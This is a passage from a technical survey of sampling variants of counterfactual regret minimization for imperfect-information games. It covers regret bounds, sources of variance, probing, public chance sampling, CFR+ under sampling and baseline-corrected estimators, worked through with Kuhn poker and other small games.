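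In the fifth row, player 1 passes with the King, folds to a bet and loses a chip. The program then raises the regret for betting. This is correct here only by coincidence, because any losing episode raises the regret of whatever the player did not do. The same rule can also raise the regret of a worse action. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2011) works through the hand in which the King bets and the Queen folds. From that one episode, player 2 gets a regret of +1 for calling and −1 for folding, although calling would have lost 2 chips instead of 1. The average over all hands is still the +1/12 that full CFR finds, because hands against the Jack offset this error.

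The noise directly affects the next strategy. After "bet, call", regret matching makes player 1 always bet the King. After "pass, pass", the regrets are −1 for betting and +1 for passing, so player 1 will always pass the King. If the first episode deals player 1 the King, there is a 5/8 chance that the next strategy always bets it and a 3/8 chance that it always passes, whereas full CFR would always bet.

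Suppose the current strategy always passes with the King. Without exploration, the algorithm would never sample the bet while that strategy lasted, and would keep recording a value of zero for it. With an exploration rate of 0.2, player 1 still bets the King one time in ten. If player 2 calls such a bet, the weight is $2/0.1 = 20$, and the regret for betting jumps by 20 in one step. A jump that large can correct the mistake at once, but on another hand it can create one. The exploration rate has to be chosen by experiment, and the guarantees get worse as the probability of sampling the rarest episode falls.

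The other three algorithms estimate the same regret in the same position, so their noise is easy to compare.

| Algorithm | Finished histories examined per update of player 1 | Variance of the estimated regret for betting the King |
|---|---|---|
| Full CFR | 30 | 0 |
| Chance sampling | 5 | 0.031 |
| External sampling | 2 or 3 | 0.057 |
| Outcome sampling | 1 | 0.69 |

In chance sampling, the only noise comes from whether player 1 is dealt the King. External sampling adds a little more by sampling player 2's actions. Outcome sampling also samples one of player 1's own actions, where external sampling tries both, and this increases the noise by a factor of twelve. Outcome sampling examines less than half as many histories as external sampling, but by this measure that doesn't make up for the added noise in Kuhn poker, where a program can easily examine all thirty. It starts to make sense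 in games where an external-sampling pass takes a lot of computation, or where the learner has no simulator and can only get one episode at a time.

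## The 2009 regret bounds and experiments

Outcome sampling needs many episodes to average out its noise. To study how many are needed, Lanctot and colleagues (2009) proved upper bounds on each algorithm's regret after $T$ iterations and ran the algorithms on four games. Outcome sampling had by far the worst bound of the family, but in the experiments it usually beat full CFR, and in one game it also beat external sampling.

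### The M-value and the three bounds

The original bound for full CFR grows with the number of information sets. Lanctot and colleagues replaced that number with a smaller one, the M-value, which also appears in their bounds for the sampling algorithms. To compute it, sort player $i$'s information sets into groups according to the actions that the player has taken so far, ignoring everything the player has seen. If $\mathcal{B}_i$ is the collection of groups, then

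$$M_i = \sum_{B \in \mathcal{B}_i} \sqrt{|B|}.$$

In Kuhn poker, the first player has three information sets before acting, one for each card, and three more after passing and facing a bet. These form two groups of three, so $M_1 = 2\sqrt{3} \approx 3.46$. The second player has not yet acted at any of their six information sets, so all six form one group and $M_2 = \sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$.

The M-value lies between $\sqrt{|\mathcal{I}_i|}$ and $|\mathcal{I}_i|$. It is low when a player's information sets differ mainly in what the player has seen, as in poker, and high when they differ in the player's own past actions.

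The bound for full CFR is

$$R_i^T \le \frac{\Delta_i \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}}\; M_i.$$

For external sampling, with probability at least $1-p$,

$$R_i^T \le \frac{\Delta_i \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}} \left( M_i + \frac{\sqrt{2\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\,|\mathcal{B}_i|}}{\sqrt{p}} \right).$$

For outcome sampling, again with probability at least $1-p$,

$$R_i^T \le \frac{1}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\Delta_i \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}} \left( M_i + \frac{\sqrt{2\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\,|\mathcal{B}_i|}}{\sqrt{p}} \right).$$

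Here $p$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and $\delta$ is the smallest probability with which the program samples any finished history that the opponent and chance could lead to.

These are the forms in Lanctot's 2013 thesis. The 2009 paper has the simpler factor $(1 + \sqrt{2}/\sqrt{p})\,M_i$ in place of the sum in brackets, but the last step of its proof assumes that $M_i$ is at least $\sqrt{|\mathcal{I}_i||\mathcal{B}_i|}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that $M_i$ is at most this value, with equality only when all the groups have the same size, as they do in Kuhn poker. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), which introduced Deep CFR, starts its convergence proof from the thesis version.

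All three bounds fall as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the guaranteed regret takes four times as many iterations. For external sampling with $p = 0.05$ and groups of equal size, the bound is 7.3 times that of full CFR, so the same guarantee takes about 54 times as many iterations. When the groups are equal, this factor doesn't grow with the size of the game. The computation saved per iteration does grow, because external sampling visits only about the square root of the number of histories. External sampling therefore needs less computation in total in a large enough game, which Lanctot and colleagues considered their most exciting theoretical result.

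### How the proof works

The proof first shows that the regrets in the program's table stay small, then that the true regrets are close to them.

Regret matching has a guarantee that adapts to the size of the payoffs. If the payoffs at a decision differ by at most $\Delta_t$ in round $t$, the average regret for any action after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{1}{T}\sqrt{|A| \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t^2}.$$

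Regret matching picks its mixture so that the new regrets, weighted by the positive regrets accumulated so far, sum to zero. Geometrically, each round adds a step at a right angle to the total, so the squared length of the total grows by at most the squared length of the step. After $T$ steps of similar size, the length is at most proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, and dividing by $T$ gives an average regret at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

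In outcome sampling, the sampled regrets at an information set have a range of at most $\Delta_i/\delta$, because the program divides by a sampling probability of at least $\delta$. An episode passes through at most one information set in each group, since the player has taken a different number of actions at each information set in the episode. The sum of squared ranges per iteration therefore has the same bound for a group of 100 information sets as for a group of one. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the group contributes a factor of $\sqrt{100}$, rather than the 100 it would contribute if every information set could have the full range on every iteration. Adding up these factors over the groups gives the M-value.

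The same reasoning applies to external sampling, with $\delta = 1$. Once the program has fixed the deal and the opponent's plan, the player can reach only one information set in each group. The only weights left in the sampled regret are then the player's own probabilities, which sum to at most 1.

The last step compares the sampled regrets with the true ones. The error in each iteration is zero on average given all earlier iterations, so errors from different iterations are uncorrelated. The mean square of the total error therefore grows in proportion to $T$, and the typical error of the average regret is again proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. By a version of Markov's inequality, a random quantity exceeds $k$ times its root mean square with probability at most $1/k^2$. Setting $k = 1/\sqrt{p}$ gives the second term in the brackets.

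The theorem bounds regret, which in turn bounds the exploitability of the exact average strategies. A program that uses optimistic averaging outputs slightly different strategies, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

### What the factor 1/δ costs

The sampling probabilities of all finished histories add up to 1, so $\delta$ can never exceed $1/|Z|$, where $|Z|$ is the number of finished histories. The factor $1/\delta$ multiplies the regret, which falls only with the square root of $T$, so the bound requires at least $|Z|^2$ times as many iterations as full CFR. Lanctot argues in the thesis that total time is unaffected because an iteration of outcome sampling takes $1/|Z|$ as much computation as one of full CFR, but that saving offsets only one factor of $|Z|$.

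The situation is better than this when the opponent does not explore. The proof uses $\delta$ only to limit the importance weight, and the probabilities of the opponent and chance cancel out of that weight. What matters is then the smallest probability with which the program samples the player's own moves. With exploration rate $\epsilon$ and $A$ actions, the program samples an action that the current strategy never plays with probability $\epsilon/A$. Over $d$ decisions by the player, the effective value can therefore be as small as

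$$\delta = \left(\frac{\epsilon}{A}\right)^d.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.6$, three actions and ten decisions, $\delta = 0.2^{10}$ and $1/\delta$ is about 9.8 million. The number of episodes needed for a given guarantee grows with the square of $1/\delta$, so it is about 95 trillion times the number of iterations external sampling needs. With twenty decisions, $1/\delta$ itself is about 95 trillion. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) likewise notes that exploration guarantees every history can come up, but with a penalty that grows exponentially with the depth of the game.

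For the first player in Kuhn poker, who makes at most two decisions, the bounds are only modestly worse. The table gives the number of iterations after which they guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01 chips. For the sampling methods, the guarantee has a 5 percent risk of failure. The exploration rate is 0.6.

| Algorithm | Factor 1/δ | Iterations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full CFR | none | 3.8 million |
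| External sampling | 1 | 206 million |
| Outcome sampling | 11 | 25 billion |

The original bound for full CFR required more than eleven million iterations, so the M-value cuts the figure by two thirds.

### Four games

Lanctot and colleagues tested the algorithms on games small enough for a program to compute exploitability exactly.

- One-Card Poker is Kuhn poker with a deck of 500 cards.
- In Goofspiel, each player holds cards numbered 1 to 7 and secretly bids one of them for each of seven point cards. In this version the players learn who won each bid, but not which cards were played.
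- Latent Tic-Tac-Toe is tic-tac-toe in which a move stays hidden until after the opponent's next move, and is lost if the square turns out to be taken.
- In Princess and Monster, a monster hunts a princess in the dark on a three-by-three grid for up to 13 steps, and neither knows where the other is. The princess earns more the longer she escapes.

The table shows their sizes and the average time per iteration on 2009 hardware.

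| Game | Histories (millions) | Information sets | Longest game (moves) | Full CFR | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Card Poker | 22.4 | 2,000 | 5 | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
| Goofspiel | 98.3 | 3.3 million | 14 | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |
| Latent Tic-Tac-Toe | 70.4 | 16 million | 18 | 38 s | 70 ms | 62 µs |
| Princess and Monster | 91.8 | 20,000 | 13 | 120 s | 28 ms | 85 µs |

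(The first figure for One-Card Poker looks ten times too high. A deck of 500 cards allows 249,500 deals, and with nine histories for each deal this makes about 2.2 million.)

Outcome sampling plays more than 700,000 episodes of Goofspiel in the time full CFR takes for one iteration. Because iterations differ so much between the algorithms, Lanctot and colleagues plotted exploitability against the number of histories each algorithm had visited. They reported that plots against running time looked nearly identical.

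The sampling methods usually beat full CFR, often by a lot. In Goofspiel, both brought exploitability below 0.5 after a few million visits, while full CFR needed 2.5 billion. External sampling beat full CFR by a wide margin in every game except Latent Tic-Tac-Toe.

Outcome sampling did better than external sampling in Goofspiel but worse than full CFR in Latent Tic-Tac-Toe. The latter result is partly due to pruning, which lets CFR skip any part of the tree that the opponent's current strategy never enters. The first iteration of CFR in Latent Tic-Tac-Toe visited 142 million histories, and later ones as few as 5 million, probably because the players quickly stopped making moves that are bad whatever the opponent does. Outcome sampling gains little from pruning because it keeps exploring those moves.

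Lanctot repeated the comparison in the thesis, with five runs per setting and narrow error bars, and added a version of Bluff in which one player has two dice and the other has one. This time external sampling beat full CFR in every game. Outcome sampling did relatively poorly in Bluff, which Lanctot again attributes to exploring a large number of bad moves, but it was still slightly ahead of external sampling in Goofspiel. A plausible explanation is that Goofspiel's point cards come up from highest to lowest, so the first few bids matter most, and outcome sampling updates the top of the tree far more often for the same number of visits. No experiment tested this, for example by reversing the order of the cards.

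For poker, the research group at Alberta preferred external sampling and based its program Hyperborean on it. Hyperborean won part of the no-limit event at the annual computer poker competition.

### Bounds and actual speed

The bounds poorly predict how fast the algorithms converged in these experiments. Goofspiel has an M-value of 89,884, up to seven actions and payoffs from −1 to 1. With these values, the bound for full CFR guarantees an exploitability of 0.5 only after about 3.6 trillion iterations. In the experiment, full CFR needed 2.5 billion node visits, or about 25 walks through the tree.

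The bound for outcome sampling is weaker still. A player makes six real choices in Goofspiel, since the last card is forced, and with $\epsilon = 0.6$ the player's own moves alone make $1/\delta$ about 108,000. In practice, outcome sampling needed only about a thousandth of the visits that full CFR did, or a few hundred thousand episodes, although the bounds suggested it would be far slower.

The bounds are consistent with the experiments. A worst-case bound limits regret in any game with the same constants and against any sequence of opponent strategies, but the actual regret can be far lower, so a larger bound doesn't imply that an algorithm is slower on a particular game. The factor $1/\delta$ also comes from allowing every episode the largest possible weight, although episodes with that weight are extremely rare. In 2012, Gibson, Lanctot and colleagues proved a bound that takes the variance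 of the estimates into account (*Generalized Sampling and Variance in Counterfactual Regret Minimization*), and Burch, Lanctot and colleagues tightened the bounds for CFR and its popular sampling variants (*Efficient Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Games with Many Player Actions*).

Still, the experiments give little reason to dismiss the exponential factor. None of the games lasts more than 18 moves, so the factor could not grow much, and outcome sampling did worse than full CFR in the longest game. That is only one game, and pruning may explain the result, but one would expect the same result if game length matters.

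### Why an exploration rate of 0.6

Lanctot and colleagues tried different exploration rates and found that 0.6 worked well in all four games. They thought this was interesting because the bound is smallest when $\delta$ is largest, and sampling closer to uniform makes $\delta$ larger. In the example with three actions and ten decisions, $1/\delta$ is 59,049 if the player explores on every move and 9.8 million at a rate of 0.6. Going by the bound, full exploration should be 165 times better.

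Their explanation is that sampling likely outcomes more often helps. Consider the same player at the first of the ten decisions, and suppose the current strategy always plays one particular action at each of the nine later ones. If the player departs from that strategy at any of the nine, the sampled values at the first decision are zero, because the current strategy could not have finished the episode that way. With uniformly random moves, the player follows the current strategy at all nine decisions in one episode out of 19,683. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the player chooses the strategy's action with probability 0.6 each time, and follows it at all nine in one episode out of 99. The bound depends only on the largest weight that could occur, not on how many episodes contribute nothing.

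Too little exploration also causes problems. At a rate of 0.2, the player tries an action outside the current strategy once in 15 visits instead of once in five, and the weight on that sample is three times as large.

In the thesis, Lanctot compared eight exploration rates from 0.2 to 1.0 on one-die Bluff and six-card Goofspiel. When the program updated the players in separate episodes, rates between 0.5 and 0.8 did well, and 0.6 was a good choice overall. There is no reason to expect the same rate to suit much longer games. With fifty later decisions instead of nine, a player exploring at a rate of 0.6 would follow the current strategy throughout in about one episode in 120 billion. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* also concludes that the rate must be tuned carefully in deeper games.

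### Playing against an unknown opponent

Against an unknown opponent, outcome sampling works much like Exp3, the slot-machine algorithm from *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995). Exp3 keeps a score for each machine. In each round it usually picks a machine at random, favoring high scores, but with a small probability it picks uniformly. It then updates the scores with the importance-weighted payoff. Outcome sampling does the same at every information set on the path of an episode, with regret matching in place of Exp3's exponential scores. The main difference is that a game has several decisions in a row, so the probabilities multiply.

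With $d$ decisions per game, the chance of making at least one random move is at most $\epsilon d$, so exploring lowers the player's average payoff per game by at most $\epsilon d \Delta_i$. The regret bound adds a term proportional to $(A/\epsilon)^d/\sqrt{T}$, which grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Setting $\epsilon$ proportional to $T^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ balances the two terms, and the guaranteed average regret then falls at the same rate. This choice of $\epsilon$ depends on the number of games $T$, so the player must know $T$ in advance.

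The resulting guarantee is very weak. For a single decision, the guaranteed regret falls as $T^{-1/4}$, whereas the journal version of the Exp3 paper, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), achieves roughly $T^{-1/2}$ by using the average squared size of the estimates in its analysis instead of the largest estimate. For ten decisions the exponent is −1/22, so halving the guaranteed regret takes about four million times as many games. Algorithms from 2020 onwards avoid the exponential factor.

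Lanctot and colleagues ran no experiments on online play. They left a comparison with Lagrangian Hedging to future work. That earlier method for the same problem can require a computationally intensive optimization before every game.

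## Where the variance comes from and the first remedies (2012–2017)

The 2009 bound for outcome sampling depends on the largest possible importance weight, however rarely it occurs. In 2012 Gibson and colleagues proved a bound that also depends on the variance of the estimates. This gave researchers a new way to try to speed up the algorithm, by reducing the variance, and how to do that depends on where the variance comes from.

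### A bound that depends on variance

The theorem covers any estimator of the counterfactual values that is bounded and unbiased, meaning correct on average. Let $\hat\Delta_i$ be the largest possible difference between its estimates for two actions at the same information set. Let $\mathrm{Var}$ be the variance of the error in an estimated regret, taken at the iteration, information set and action where it is largest. Then, with probability at least $1-p$,

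$$R_i^T \le \left(\hat\Delta_i + \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}}}{\sqrt{p}}\right) \frac{|\mathcal{I}_i|\,\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Of two estimators with the same range, the one with the lower variance has the better guarantee. The estimates also no longer have to come from a sampled block of finished histories. A program can use extra episodes, stored guesses or anything else, as long as the estimates are correct on average. Bias is more serious than variance because it adds a term to the bound that does not shrink however long the program runs.

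The factor $1/\delta$ remains, since outcome sampling has $\hat\Delta_i = \Delta_i/\delta$. But the variance can be much smaller than the range suggests, because episodes with enormous weights are rare. If no payoff exceeds $u$ in absolute value, the average squared estimate is at most $u^2/\delta$, so the standard deviation is at most $u/\sqrt{\delta}$. For a player with ten decisions, three actions and an exploration rate of 0.6, $1/\delta$ is 9.8 million and its square root is 3,125.

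The range enters the bound through the regret-matching part of the proof, where Gibson and colleagues assume that every step has the largest possible size. Using the average squared step instead gives a bound on the expected regret that does not contain the range. The later analysis of Exp3 improved on the first in the same way. Even so, 3,125 is large, and this figure still grows exponentially with the length of the game.

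### Three sources of noise

Davis, Schmid and Bowling separate the noise into three parts in *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games* (2019). All three appear in the first iteration on Kuhn poker, when the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, while folding loses 1. The true regret for calling is +1/12.

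Continuation noise comes from how the sampled episode happened to continue. Against the Jack, calling is worth 1.5 more than the current coin-flipping strategy, but the program records this difference as +2 if it called and +1 if it folded. Against the King, calling is worth 0.5 less, but the program records −2 if it called and +1 if it folded.

Hidden-history noise arises because an episode contains only one of the hands the opponent might hold. Even a program that valued each history perfectly would record 1.5 in one episode and −0.5 in another, but a player who can't see the opponent's card needs their average, 0.5.

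Visit noise arises because each episode misses some information sets. Five episodes in six never reach "I hold the Queen and my opponent has bet", so they add nothing to its regrets. Even with the exact average of 0.5, a program would record 0.5 in one episode out of six and zero in the others, instead of 1/12 every time.

These parts add up to the total variance. The table shows how much each one contributes for calling with the Queen and for the first player's bet with the King, the example used earlier.

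| Source of noise | Calling a bet with the Queen | Betting the King |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Hidden history | 0.17 | 0 |
| Visits | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total variance | 0.41 | 0.69 |

The King has no hidden-history noise because it beats both cards the opponent could hold, and a coin-flipping opponent plays both the same way. Visit noise is small in both cases only because Kuhn poker has so few information sets. If a fraction $\rho$ of episodes reaches an information set, visit noise alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ times its mean. If one episode in a million reaches it, the standard deviation is about a thousand times the mean.

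### Trying more of the player's own actions

Outcome sampling assigns a value of zero to every action the episode did not take. Probing, which Gibson and colleagues introduced along with their theorem, replaces these zeros with unbiased estimates of the actions' values. For each action skipped at one of the player's decisions, the program returns to that decision, takes the action, plays to the end of the game with the current strategies, and uses the payoff as the estimate.

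Suppose player 1 bets with the King and player 2 calls, for a payoff of 2. The program then returns to the same deal and passes instead, and player 2 also passes, for a payoff of 1. The two actions now have values of 2 and 1, where outcome sampling would have given them 4 and 0. In this position, probing cuts the variance from 0.69 to about 0.10. External sampling cuts it further, to 0.057, and takes no more work in so small a game. In a large game, probing takes much less computation than external sampling, because the number of extra episodes grows with the number of decisions and actions instead of with the size of the tree.

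Probing removes the importance weights for the current and later decisions, but not for the player's earlier moves, because the program must still sample those moves to reach the information set. In the ten-decision example, the weight at the last decision can still reach about two million, compared with 9.8 million without probing.

Gibson and colleagues applied probing to sampling schemes that already tried several actions, so their results provide little evidence about its effect on single episodes. In Goofspiel, the program always tried the lowest and highest bids and tried each of the others half the time. At the first decision of six-card Goofspiel, probing reduced the average variance from 0.295 to 0.133. With the same running time, it reduced exploitability by 31 percent in seven-card Goofspiel, 18 percent in a simplified version of limit hold'em and 10 percent in Bluff with two dice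 each. The Bluff result was not statistically significant. The square root of the variance fell by 33 percent, close to the reduction in exploitability in Goofspiel, but the two measurements come from different versions of the game and the match may be luck.

Average-strategy sampling, which Gibson, Burch and colleagues published in a separate paper in 2012, decides which actions are worth trying. Only the regrets at information sets that the best alternative strategy would reach count towards a player's overall regret. Nobody knows the best alternative in advance, but the player's own average strategy approaches it as both players near equilibrium. The program therefore tries each action independently with probability

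$$\rho(I,a) = \max\left(\epsilon,\; \frac{\beta + \tau\, s_i(I,a)}{\beta + \sum_b s_i(I,b)}\right),$$

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Here $s_i(I,a)$ is the running total from which CFR computes the average strategy. Gibson, Burch and colleagues settled on $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\tau = 1000$ and $\beta = 10^6$. At the start $\beta$ dominates and the program tries everything, as in external sampling. Later it always tries any action that the average strategy plays at least once in a thousand times. An action that the average strategy plays once in ten thousand times gets a try on one visit in ten, and an action it never plays gets one visit in twenty.

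Average-strategy sampling was tested on a two-round version of no-limit hold'em with stacks of 20 to 40 chips, where a larger stack allows more possible bets. With 36 chips, the game had about 68 million information sets, and average-strategy sampling reached an exploitability 54 percent better than that of external sampling for the same number of visited histories. The advantage mostly grew with stack size, and there was little difference at 20 and 22 chips. Outcome sampling with an exploration rate of 0.5 did so much worse than the other methods that it was left out of the comparison across stack sizes.

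One would not have expected this success from the regret bound. An action sampled one time in twenty has a weight of 20, so ten such actions in a row have a weight of about ten trillion, while external sampling has no such factor. But the typical size of the estimates again matters more than the largest, because these weights mostly fall on actions that the player's own strategy rarely uses and so usually have little effect on the values further up the tree.

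### Sampling fewer of the cards

Other researchers reduced noise by sampling less. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Approximation through Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) modifies chance sampling, which deals all the cards at random and tries every move of both players. The new method, public chance sampling, randomly draws only the cards that both players can see and goes through every possible private hand of both players at once.

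Considering all the opponent's hands removes the hidden-history noise, and considering all the player's own hands reduces visit noise by updating many more information sets per iteration. Johanson and colleagues found that, in two small versions of hold'em, either method alone converged more slowly than plain chance sampling because the gain from each iteration didn't make up for its extra time. The two together converged much faster than chance sampling because they can share computation.

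At the end of the game, with five public cards on the table, each player has 1,081 possible hands, so comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. If the program sorts the hands by strength, it can instead go through the list once, keeping a running total of the probability that the opponent holds a weaker hand. That gives the value of every hand in about a thousand steps, plus a small correction for hands that share a card.

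Public chance sampling did best where the program treated many hands as different. In the coarsest simplification of hold'em, with 3.6 million information sets, chance sampling was faster, because many of the hands that public chance sampling updated together belonged to the same group. As the simplification became finer, up to 118.6 million information sets, public chance sampling caught up and then overtook it. In a still larger version, its strategies also did better at every checkpoint against the 2010 version of Hyperborean, the Alberta program.

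Bluff and Kuhn poker have no public chance moves, so in these games public chance sampling draws nothing and is full CFR with the calculations in a better order. In Bluff with two dice each, one pass does the work of 441 passes of ordinary CFR, and the method converged significantly faster than chance sampling. So part of sampling's advantage over full CFR in 2009 came from the slow way programs then traversed the tree.

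Lanctot tried two more ways of handling chance in the 2013 thesis, both on Bluff with one die per player. Paired chance sampling uses antithetic variates, a standard statistical method that pairs each lucky outcome with an unlucky one. For example, to estimate the average total of five dice, one can roll them once and then count each roll $x$ again as $7 - x$. The two totals always average 17.5, the exact answer. In Bluff the gain was small but statistically significant. Common chance sampling tries all the updating player's rolls against the same sampled opponent roll. It converged slightly more slowly than ordinary chance sampling, probably because it has to walk the tree below each of those rolls.

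*Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Schmid, Burch and colleagues, 2018) describes the gains from probing and from Lanctot's chance techniques as modest. These methods also require more access to the game than outcome sampling does. Probing and average-strategy sampling need a perfect simulator, and public chance sampling needs the chance probabilities and both players' strategies for every hand. They can help someone who has the rules of a game compute an equilibrium, but a player who only sees whole episodes cannot use any of them.

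A learner using outcome sampling could draw its own moves partly from its average strategy, because the method stays correct on average with any sampling strategy that gives every action a positive probability. Gibson, Burch and colleagues tested only the version that tries several actions at each decision.

### Steering episodes during play

If a program runs ordinary outcome sampling while it thinks before a move, most of the episodes go to positions that the real game has already left behind. In *Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2015), Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling proposed online outcome sampling, which directs a share of the episodes towards the current position.

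Online outcome sampling steers only some episodes toward the current point in the game, because the right move there depends on the opponent's strategy at earlier decisions, and that strategy can improve only if other episodes take different paths. It accounts for this mix of steered and ordinary episodes when computing the importance weights.

Suppose the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet, both players still choose each action with probability 1/2, and the program steers half of its episodes toward this situation. In a steered episode, it deals itself the Queen, gives the opponent the Jack or the King with equal probability, and makes the opponent bet. The episode in which the opponent has the Jack and the Queen calls has probability 1/24 in ordinary sampling and 1/4 in a steered episode, so its overall probability is 7/48, or 3.5 times the ordinary rate. The variance of the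 regret for calling falls from 0.41 to 0.11. The noise increases elsewhere in the game, because the other episodes come up half as often and their weights double.

Steering needs a simulator that can deal hands consistent with what the player has seen. It also requires both players' strategies and the chance probabilities, because the steered opponent does not follow its own strategy and the factors no longer cancel. Lisy (2014), a doctoral dissertation, adapts Monte Carlo CFR to this kind of search, and the resulting algorithms provably converge to equilibrium as computation time grows.

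In *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games*, Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý (2018) use Monte Carlo CFR to solve the rest of the game afresh before each move, without going back to the start. To keep the new strategy consistent with the parts of the game it ignores, the program stores how much the opponent could have earned by playing differently earlier, and does not let the opponent earn more than that by reaching the current position.

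Brown and Sandholm's coin game shows why this is enough. Player 1 can sell the coin for 0.5 if it shows heads and for −0.5 if it shows tails, or play and let player 2 guess the side. Let $x$ be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. Playing then earns player 1 an average of $1 - 2x$ with heads and $2x - 1$ with tails. Keeping each average at or below the corresponding selling price requires $x \geq 1/4$ for heads and $x \leq 1/4$ for tails, so $x = 1/4$, which is the optimal strategy. Player 2 can therefore find this strategy using only the two selling prices from outside the guessing part of the game.

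Episodes that start from the current position are also shorter, so their importance weights contain fewer factors. Šustr and colleagues prove that exploitability falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the computation time. The method still needs a simulator and a way to track the opponent's possible hands.

### Why CFR+ lost its advantage

The most successful improvement to full CFR did not help when programs sampled. CFR+ differs from CFR mainly in that it resets every negative regret total to zero:

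$$Q^T(I,a) = \max\big(Q^{T-1}(I,a) + r^T(I,a),\; 0\big),$$

where $r^T(I,a)$ is the regret from iteration $T$ alone. It also gives later strategies more weight in the average. With exact regrets this is much faster than CFR. Burch reported in a 2017 thesis that the advantage disappears under sampling. Schmid and colleagues confirmed this in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and two betting rounds. The sampled versions of CFR and CFR+ performed about equally for the first million iterations. After about ten million, the sampled CFR+ was visibly worse, and the gap kept widening.

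They do not explain why, but the resetting is a likely cause. In ordinary CFR, an action that was bad for a long time builds up a large negative regret total. If the action later becomes good, its total has to climb back above zero before the program plays it again. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so it reacts faster. When the regrets are noisy, though, the negative total is also evidence that the action is bad, and it keeps the program from reacting to a few lucky samples.

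In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, passing with the King has a true regret of −0.125, and the estimate from one episode has a standard deviation of 0.83. Suppose the strategies stay fixed. After 1,000 episodes, ordinary CFR has a total regret of about −125, with a standard deviation of 26, so it almost never passes. With exact regrets, CFR+ keeps the total at zero and never passes either. With sampled regrets, the CFR+ total rises whenever an episode favors passing and stays positive until enough bad episodes cancel the increase. The total is above zero about 62 percent of the time and averages about 2, so CFR+ keeps returning to a bad action, and running it longer doesn't help.

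These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the strategies and regrets both change in a real run. The heavier weight on later strategies is unlikely to be the main problem. When the weights grow in proportion to the iteration number, the average is still about as steady as an unweighted average of three quarters as many strategies.

If this explanation is right, CFR+ should recover its advantage once the estimates are accurate enough.

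## Baselines that reduce the variance (2018–2019)

Baselines, which are guesses at what each action is worth, provided the accurate estimates that CFR+ needed. Outcome sampling records a value of zero for every action the episode did not take. Schmid and colleagues replaced the zero with a baseline and corrected the value of the action taken so that the average stayed the same. They called the method VR-MCCFR, for variance-reduced Monte Carlo CFR.

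### Subtracting a guess and adding it back

Statisticians know this trick as a control variate. Suppose you want the mean of a noisy quantity $X$, and you can also observe a related quantity $Y$ whose mean you already know. You then record $X - Y + \mathbb{E}[Y]$ instead of $X$. The mean is still the mean of $X$, whatever $Y$ is. The variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y),$$

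which is lower than before if the covariance is more than half the variance of $Y$. If $X$ and $Y$ have little to do with each other, the variance goes up.

Take the earlier example of a program that folds with probability 0.1 and loses 1 chip when it does. With importance weighting it records −10 when it folds and 0 when it calls, for a variance of 9. Now let the program guess that folding is worth −0.8. When it calls, it records the guess, −0.8. When it folds, it records

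$$-0.8 + \frac{-1 - (-0.8)}{0.1} = -2.8.$$

The mean is $0.9 \times (-0.8) + 0.1 \times (-2.8) = -1$, which is the true payoff, and the variance is 0.36. In general, a guess $b$ for an action with payoff $u$ and sampling probability $q$ changes the variance from $u^2(1/q - 1)$ to $(u-b)^2(1/q-1)$, because the importance weight multiplies only the error of the guess. A guess of +1 would be further from the true payoff than zero is, and would raise the variance to 36.

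Poker researchers had already used control variates to measure how well programs play. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider huge, yet the result was still on the edge of statistical significance after 80,000 hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) removes much of the luck from such results. For each deal of the cards, and each move by a player whose strategy is known, it subtracts the estimated value of what happened and adds the average estimated value of what could have happened. This cut the number of hands needed in no-limit hold'em by more than a factor of ten. The method is still in use, and *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the evaluations of DeepStack and Pluribus, two of the strongest poker programs, among its landmark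 applications. But AIVAT evaluates fixed strategies, and in CFR the strategies change after every episode.

### The corrected values

VR-MCCFR plays an episode $z$ as outcome sampling does, then works backward from the payoff. Let $i$ be the player whose regrets the program is updating, and let $b(I_i(h), a)$ be the baseline for action $a$ at history $h$. The baseline depends only on $I_i(h)$, which is what player $i$ knows at $h$. The program also keeps baselines for the opponent's moves, and these too depend only on what player $i$ knows.

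At each history $h$ on the path, the estimated value of an action is

$$\hat u(h, a) = \begin{cases} b(I_i(h), a) + \dfrac{\hat u(ha) - b(I_i(h), a)}{\xi(a \mid h)} & \text{if the episode took } a, \\[2ex] b(I_i(h), a) & \text{if it did not,} \end{cases}$$

and the estimated value of the history is the average under the current strategy,

$$\hat u(h) = \sum_a \sigma(a \mid h)\,\hat u(h, a).$$

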